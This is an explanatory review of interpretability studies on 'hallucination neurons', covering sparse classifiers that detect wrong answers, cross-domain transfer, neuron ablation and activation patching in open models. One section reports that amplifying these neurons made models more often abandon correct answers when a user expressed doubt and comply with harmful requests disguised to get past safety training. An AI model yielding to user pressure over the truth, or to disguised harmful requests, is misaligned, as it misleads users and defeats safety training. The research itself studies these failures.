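The features that influence whether a model declines a question don't determine whether its answers are right. Some researchers have therefore looked for neurons that are unusually active while a model writes a wrong answer. A neuron is one unit inside a feedforward network. It computes a number, its activation, from the hidden state, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the network's output. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than one neuron in a thousand is enough to detect many wrong answers in six open models.

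### Finding the neurons

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions. They kept 1,000 questions that a model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the answer itself, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". The researchers then measured each neuron's contribution at each token:

contribution = length of the neuron's output vector / length of the whole feedforward output vector

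If the neuron's vector has a length of 0.3 and the whole output has a length of 12, the contribution is 0.025.

They averaged these contributions over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens, and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. Its task was to separate the answer tokens of wrong replies from the answer tokens of right replies and from the filler in both. This discourages the classifier from choosing neurons that respond to any answer, or that are active all the time. The fitting also included a charge for every weight:

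loss = classification penalty + λ × sum of |weight|

A large enough λ makes most weights exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are called "H-neurons", short for hallucination-associated neurons. The classifier kept about 35 of Gemma-3-4B's 348,160 neurons.

The table shows the percentage of new replies that the classifiers labelled correctly, compared with classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. Guessing would score 50%. The invented questions were about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

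| Model | Trivia, random | Trivia, H-neurons | Invented, random | Invented, H-neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.1 | 81.0 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

H-neurons also outperformed random neurons on biomedical questions and on a second set of general questions, where they scored between 63 and 76%. They failed only in Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where they scored 43.1%.

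The comparison with random neurons shows that the selected neurons are informative, but not what they respond to. The right and wrong answers in the training data came from different questions, and a model is likely to get obscure questions wrong all ten times. An H-neuron could therefore be responding to an unfamiliar subject. Page views alone were enough to detect many of the errors in Cheang and colleagues' experiment, so a baseline using the subject's popularity would have been a harder test than random neurons.

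### Compliance instead of falsehood

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors between 0 and 3 as the models generated text. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise in a question (such as that cats have feathers), followed false information in a passage, abandoned a correct answer when a user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request disguised to get past safety training. All four behaviours generally became more common as the factor increased, though not steadily. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the rate of abandoning correct answers rose and then fell.

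They conclude that H-neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the request at the expense of truth or safety. This would explain why the neurons predict errors without representing falsehood. A model that lacks a fact has to be pushed to answer, so neurons that push it to answer will be more active in wrong answers than in right ones. The results for invented things fit this explanation. Any answer about a non-existent medicine is wrong, so a classifier could do well on those questions by separating replies that attempt an answer from replies that decline.

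The evidence for this account has gaps. The published curves show only the H-neurons, so they don't rule out that scaling random neurons would have had some of the same effect. It is also sometimes right for a model to follow a passage the user supplied, even if the passage is false. None of the four tests measures mistakes on ordinary factual questions, which the researchers used to find the neurons.

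The H-neurons appear to form during pretraining. Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers from the instruct models to the corresponding base models without refitting them. The AUROC was above chance in all six base models and exceeded 0.86 on trivia in the two Mistral models. Further training also changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. But base models rarely decline anything, so their willingness to answer can't vary much. In these models, the neurons may detect something closer to difficulty or unfamiliarity.

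### Other subjects and other neurons

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the procedure in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and finding security flaws in code. They trained a classifier on each subject and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the classifier's own subject and 0.563 on the others. Classifiers transferred better between law and science, with AUROCs of about 0.7 in both directions. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements, which means it usually gave right answers a higher error score than wrong ones.

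Vaddi and Vaddi infer that each subject has its own hallucination neurons. But the tasks also differ in form, and most offer a fixed choice of answers. If a model labels code "unsafe" too often, a classifier can predict the model's errors by detecting that it is about to choose that label. The same neurons would be useless or misleading on another task. Gao and colleagues tested only short factual questions, which may be why their classifiers transferred better.

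Even within one subject, the choice of neurons is partly arbitrary. If two neurons are nearly always active together, the penalty on weights tends to make the classifier keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps depends on chance variation in the data. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in Gemma 3 4B. Its classifiers detected errors with AUROCs of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on general web questions, using between four and nine neurons for each. But 19 of the 22 neurons examined had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unchosen neuron. Refitting the classifier on resampled data produced a noticeably different set. With a penalty that spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original choices ranked near the top.

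No neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question. Four appeared in both the trivia and biomedical sets, far more than chance would produce. The trivia classifier worked well on biomedical questions, with an AUROC of 0.87, so different neurons can carry much of the same information.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, show that this information is spread across many neurons. They tested four models on medical questions, using activations from one layer before the model began its answer. Carefully selected neurons beat random ones only in sets smaller than about 50. With 500 random neurons, the AUROC was within 0.007 of the best result in every model, and higher than with all the neurons in the layer. Gao and colleagues' random sets probably did poorly because they were so small.

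### Switching the neurons off

If H-neurons cause errors, switching them off should make a model more accurate. Vaddi and Vaddi tried this in three models, and the error rate rose by 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Tripling the activations had no clear effect either. Cavus and colleagues did find an effect, but accuracy fell instead of rising. They still treat the result as support for the original causal claim.

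Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had more success with invented references. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for papers on computer science topics and checked each title, author list, year, journal or conference, and identifier. They selected neurons separately for each field and kept only those that the classifier chose in more than 12 of 20 resamplings, which reduces the arbitrariness that Cavus and colleagues describe. The table compares the two studies.

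| Study | Task | Neurons switched off | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | With random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavus and colleagues | Trivia | 9 | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| Cavus and colleagues | Biomedical (MedGemma 4B) | 7 | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Titles of references | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Authors of references | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |

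The studies may have found opposite signs because they selected neurons differently. Chen and colleagues switched off only neurons with positive weights, which are more active in errors. Cavus and colleagues included every neuron with a non-zero weight, and some of those may have been more active in right answers. Cavus and colleagues' significance test also compared the altered model with the unaltered one, not with the random control, which accounts for more than half of the drop on trivia.

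The improvement in references is the best evidence here that particular neurons contribute to factual errors, but it is small. Each test covered only 100 references, so the 6.5-point gain is about six or seven correct titles. Switching off random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, which is surprisingly large for so few neurons out of 1.77 million. This drop suggests that almost any disturbance changes which papers the model lists.

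Chen and colleagues consider amplification the clearest evidence. Multiplying the title neurons' activations by four cut title accuracy to 4.7%. But it also cut author accuracy to zero and identifier accuracy from 54.6% to 2.4%, so the model seems to have lost the ability to produce real references. Doubling the activations lowered title accuracy by only about three points. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that suppressing neurons associated with truthful answers lowered scores on TruthfulQA and other tests. An intervention that lowers accuracy is weaker evidence of a mechanism for truth than one that raises it, because a model can lose accuracy for many unrelated reasons.

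### One prompt, two answers

In most of these studies, the right and wrong answers belong to different questions, so differences in difficulty or familiarity could explain the results. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, removed those differences by sampling 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. Akarlar then studied the prompts that had at least two right and at least two wrong completions.

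Twenty-seven prompts qualified. In 20 runs of one of them, "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", the model answered correctly (Naypyidaw) 3 times and wrongly (for example, Yangon) 17 times. The subject, wording, difficulty and every hidden state up to the end of the prompt are the same in all 20 runs. The runs diverge only when the software draws the first token at random. In 23 of the 25 prompts that Akarlar analysed, the average predictions of correct and incorrect runs differed clearly by the next step.

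A probe that uses only the prompt can at best estimate how often the model will go wrong. Across all 61 prompts, the error rates predicted by Akarlar's probe had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual rates. But the correlation was close to zero or negative among the prompts about invented things and among those with false premises, and only 0.45 among the 14 factual prompts. The probe was mostly distinguishing between types of prompt, the kind of shortcut that repeated sampling avoids.

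The abrupt split is less informative than it may look, because once two runs have different first tokens, the network is processing different text. Its predictions will then usually differ even if both runs lead to a right answer. The design also covers only errors that the model makes some of the time, so it can't explain the errors on the 13 prompts that the model never got right in Akarlar's count. Most of the 27 prompts contained a false premise or asked about something invented, and only four were ordinary factual prompts, all about capital cities.

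Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compared right and wrong attempts at the same logic puzzle by Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes every token through the same layers four times. A probe read the hidden states for the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and puzzle difficulty can't explain this because both attempts in each pair were at the same puzzle. However, a language model that Kirin trained to judge the same 48 tokens from the text alone did about as well, so much of the difference was visible in the writing.

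### Spoiling and rescuing an answer

Akarlar also used activation patching to test whether a run's outcome could change after the first token. Akarlar replaced the hidden state at that token's position in one layer with the state from a run of the same prompt that had the opposite outcome, then let the model continue. Each layer had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts.

| Patch | Result counted | Best layer | Average of 28 layers | Controls |
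|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right state into a wrong run | Answer becomes right | 33.3% | 16.0% | 10.4% and 12.5% |
| Wrong state into a right run | Answer becomes wrong | 87.5% | 68.5% | None reported |

When Akarlar sampled the prompt again, the model was right 10.4% of the time. Patching in a state from a right answer to a different prompt gave 12.5%. At layer 20, patching four successive tokens instead of one raised the rescue rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar compares a wrong answer to a basin that a run falls into easily and leaves only with sustained intervention.

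A simpler explanation is that the model is usually wrong on these prompts. If it answers correctly only about a tenth of the time, a patch that just disrupted the run and made the model produce a new answer would turn many right answers wrong and correct few wrong ones. The experiment lacks a control that patches a right run with a state from another right run. If that also made half of the answers wrong, the state from the wrong run would explain little of the effect.

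The figures are also noisy. The spoiling rate at layer 20 was 87.5% in one set of trials and 58.3% in another, though both patched the same layer and token. The best of 28 layers tends to look good partly by luck, and Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory. The average rescue rate of 16.0% is barely above the controls. In a separate patching experiment, *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found no single layer whose state could restore the right token in a wrong run.

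Another limit is that the model has already received the first token of its answer as input by the time of the patch. The hidden state from a Naypyidaw run therefore carries the information that the answer began with "Nay" or something similar, and inserting it into a Yangon run may simply pass that information to the later layers. This effect would show that the model continues what it has started, but not that any part of the state represents the answer as true or false.

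*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) locates the point where an error becomes irreversible within the computation of a single token. In one example, a model was told that someone at a concert sees a bass. When asked whether the bass was a fish, it answered yes. The paper traces such errors to a familiar association, here between "bass" and "fish", that outweighs the context as the computation passes through the layers. The layer where the wrong association clearly dominates is called the "commitment layer". This is compatible with Akarlar's results, because the layers set the probabilities from which the software then draws a token.

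Their main measure is the strength of the contextually correct associations divided by the strength of all active ones, and it had a correlation of −0.86 with the hallucination rate. But calculating it requires knowing which associations are correct, so a low value partly means, by definition, that the wrong answer was winning. The measure also doesn't prove that an error is irreversible once its value settles. Proving that would require an intervention after the commitment layer.

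### What an intervention can settle

A neuron that is more active in wrong answers might help cause them. It might instead respond to an obscure subject, which makes errors likely for other reasons, or to the wrong words once the model has begun to write them. The last explanation could apply to H-neurons because Gao and colleagues measured them at the answer tokens. A more accurate classifier wouldn't show which explanation is right, since all three would produce the same correlation.

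An intervention can show what neurons do, if the result is specific enough. Gao and colleagues' scaling experiment gave them a reason to describe the neurons as promoting compliance, which the classifier alone could not have shown. Vankadaru and colleagues tried to steer models with the same kinds of signal that detected errors, but got no reliable control across 16 combinations of model and question set. Akarlar found a direction that classified answers with about 80% accuracy, but removing it from the hidden states didn't prevent errors, and the signal reappeared within two or three tokens.

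The signals may still have a causal role despite these failures, since switching off nine neurons may leave hundreds of others that have the same effect. Neurons may also be the wrong unit to change, as the partial success with attention heads in *HACK* suggests. A stronger test would suppress a whole group of correlated neurons, compare the result with equally large disturbances elsewhere, and check whether wrong answers become right while right answers to equally difficult questions stay right.
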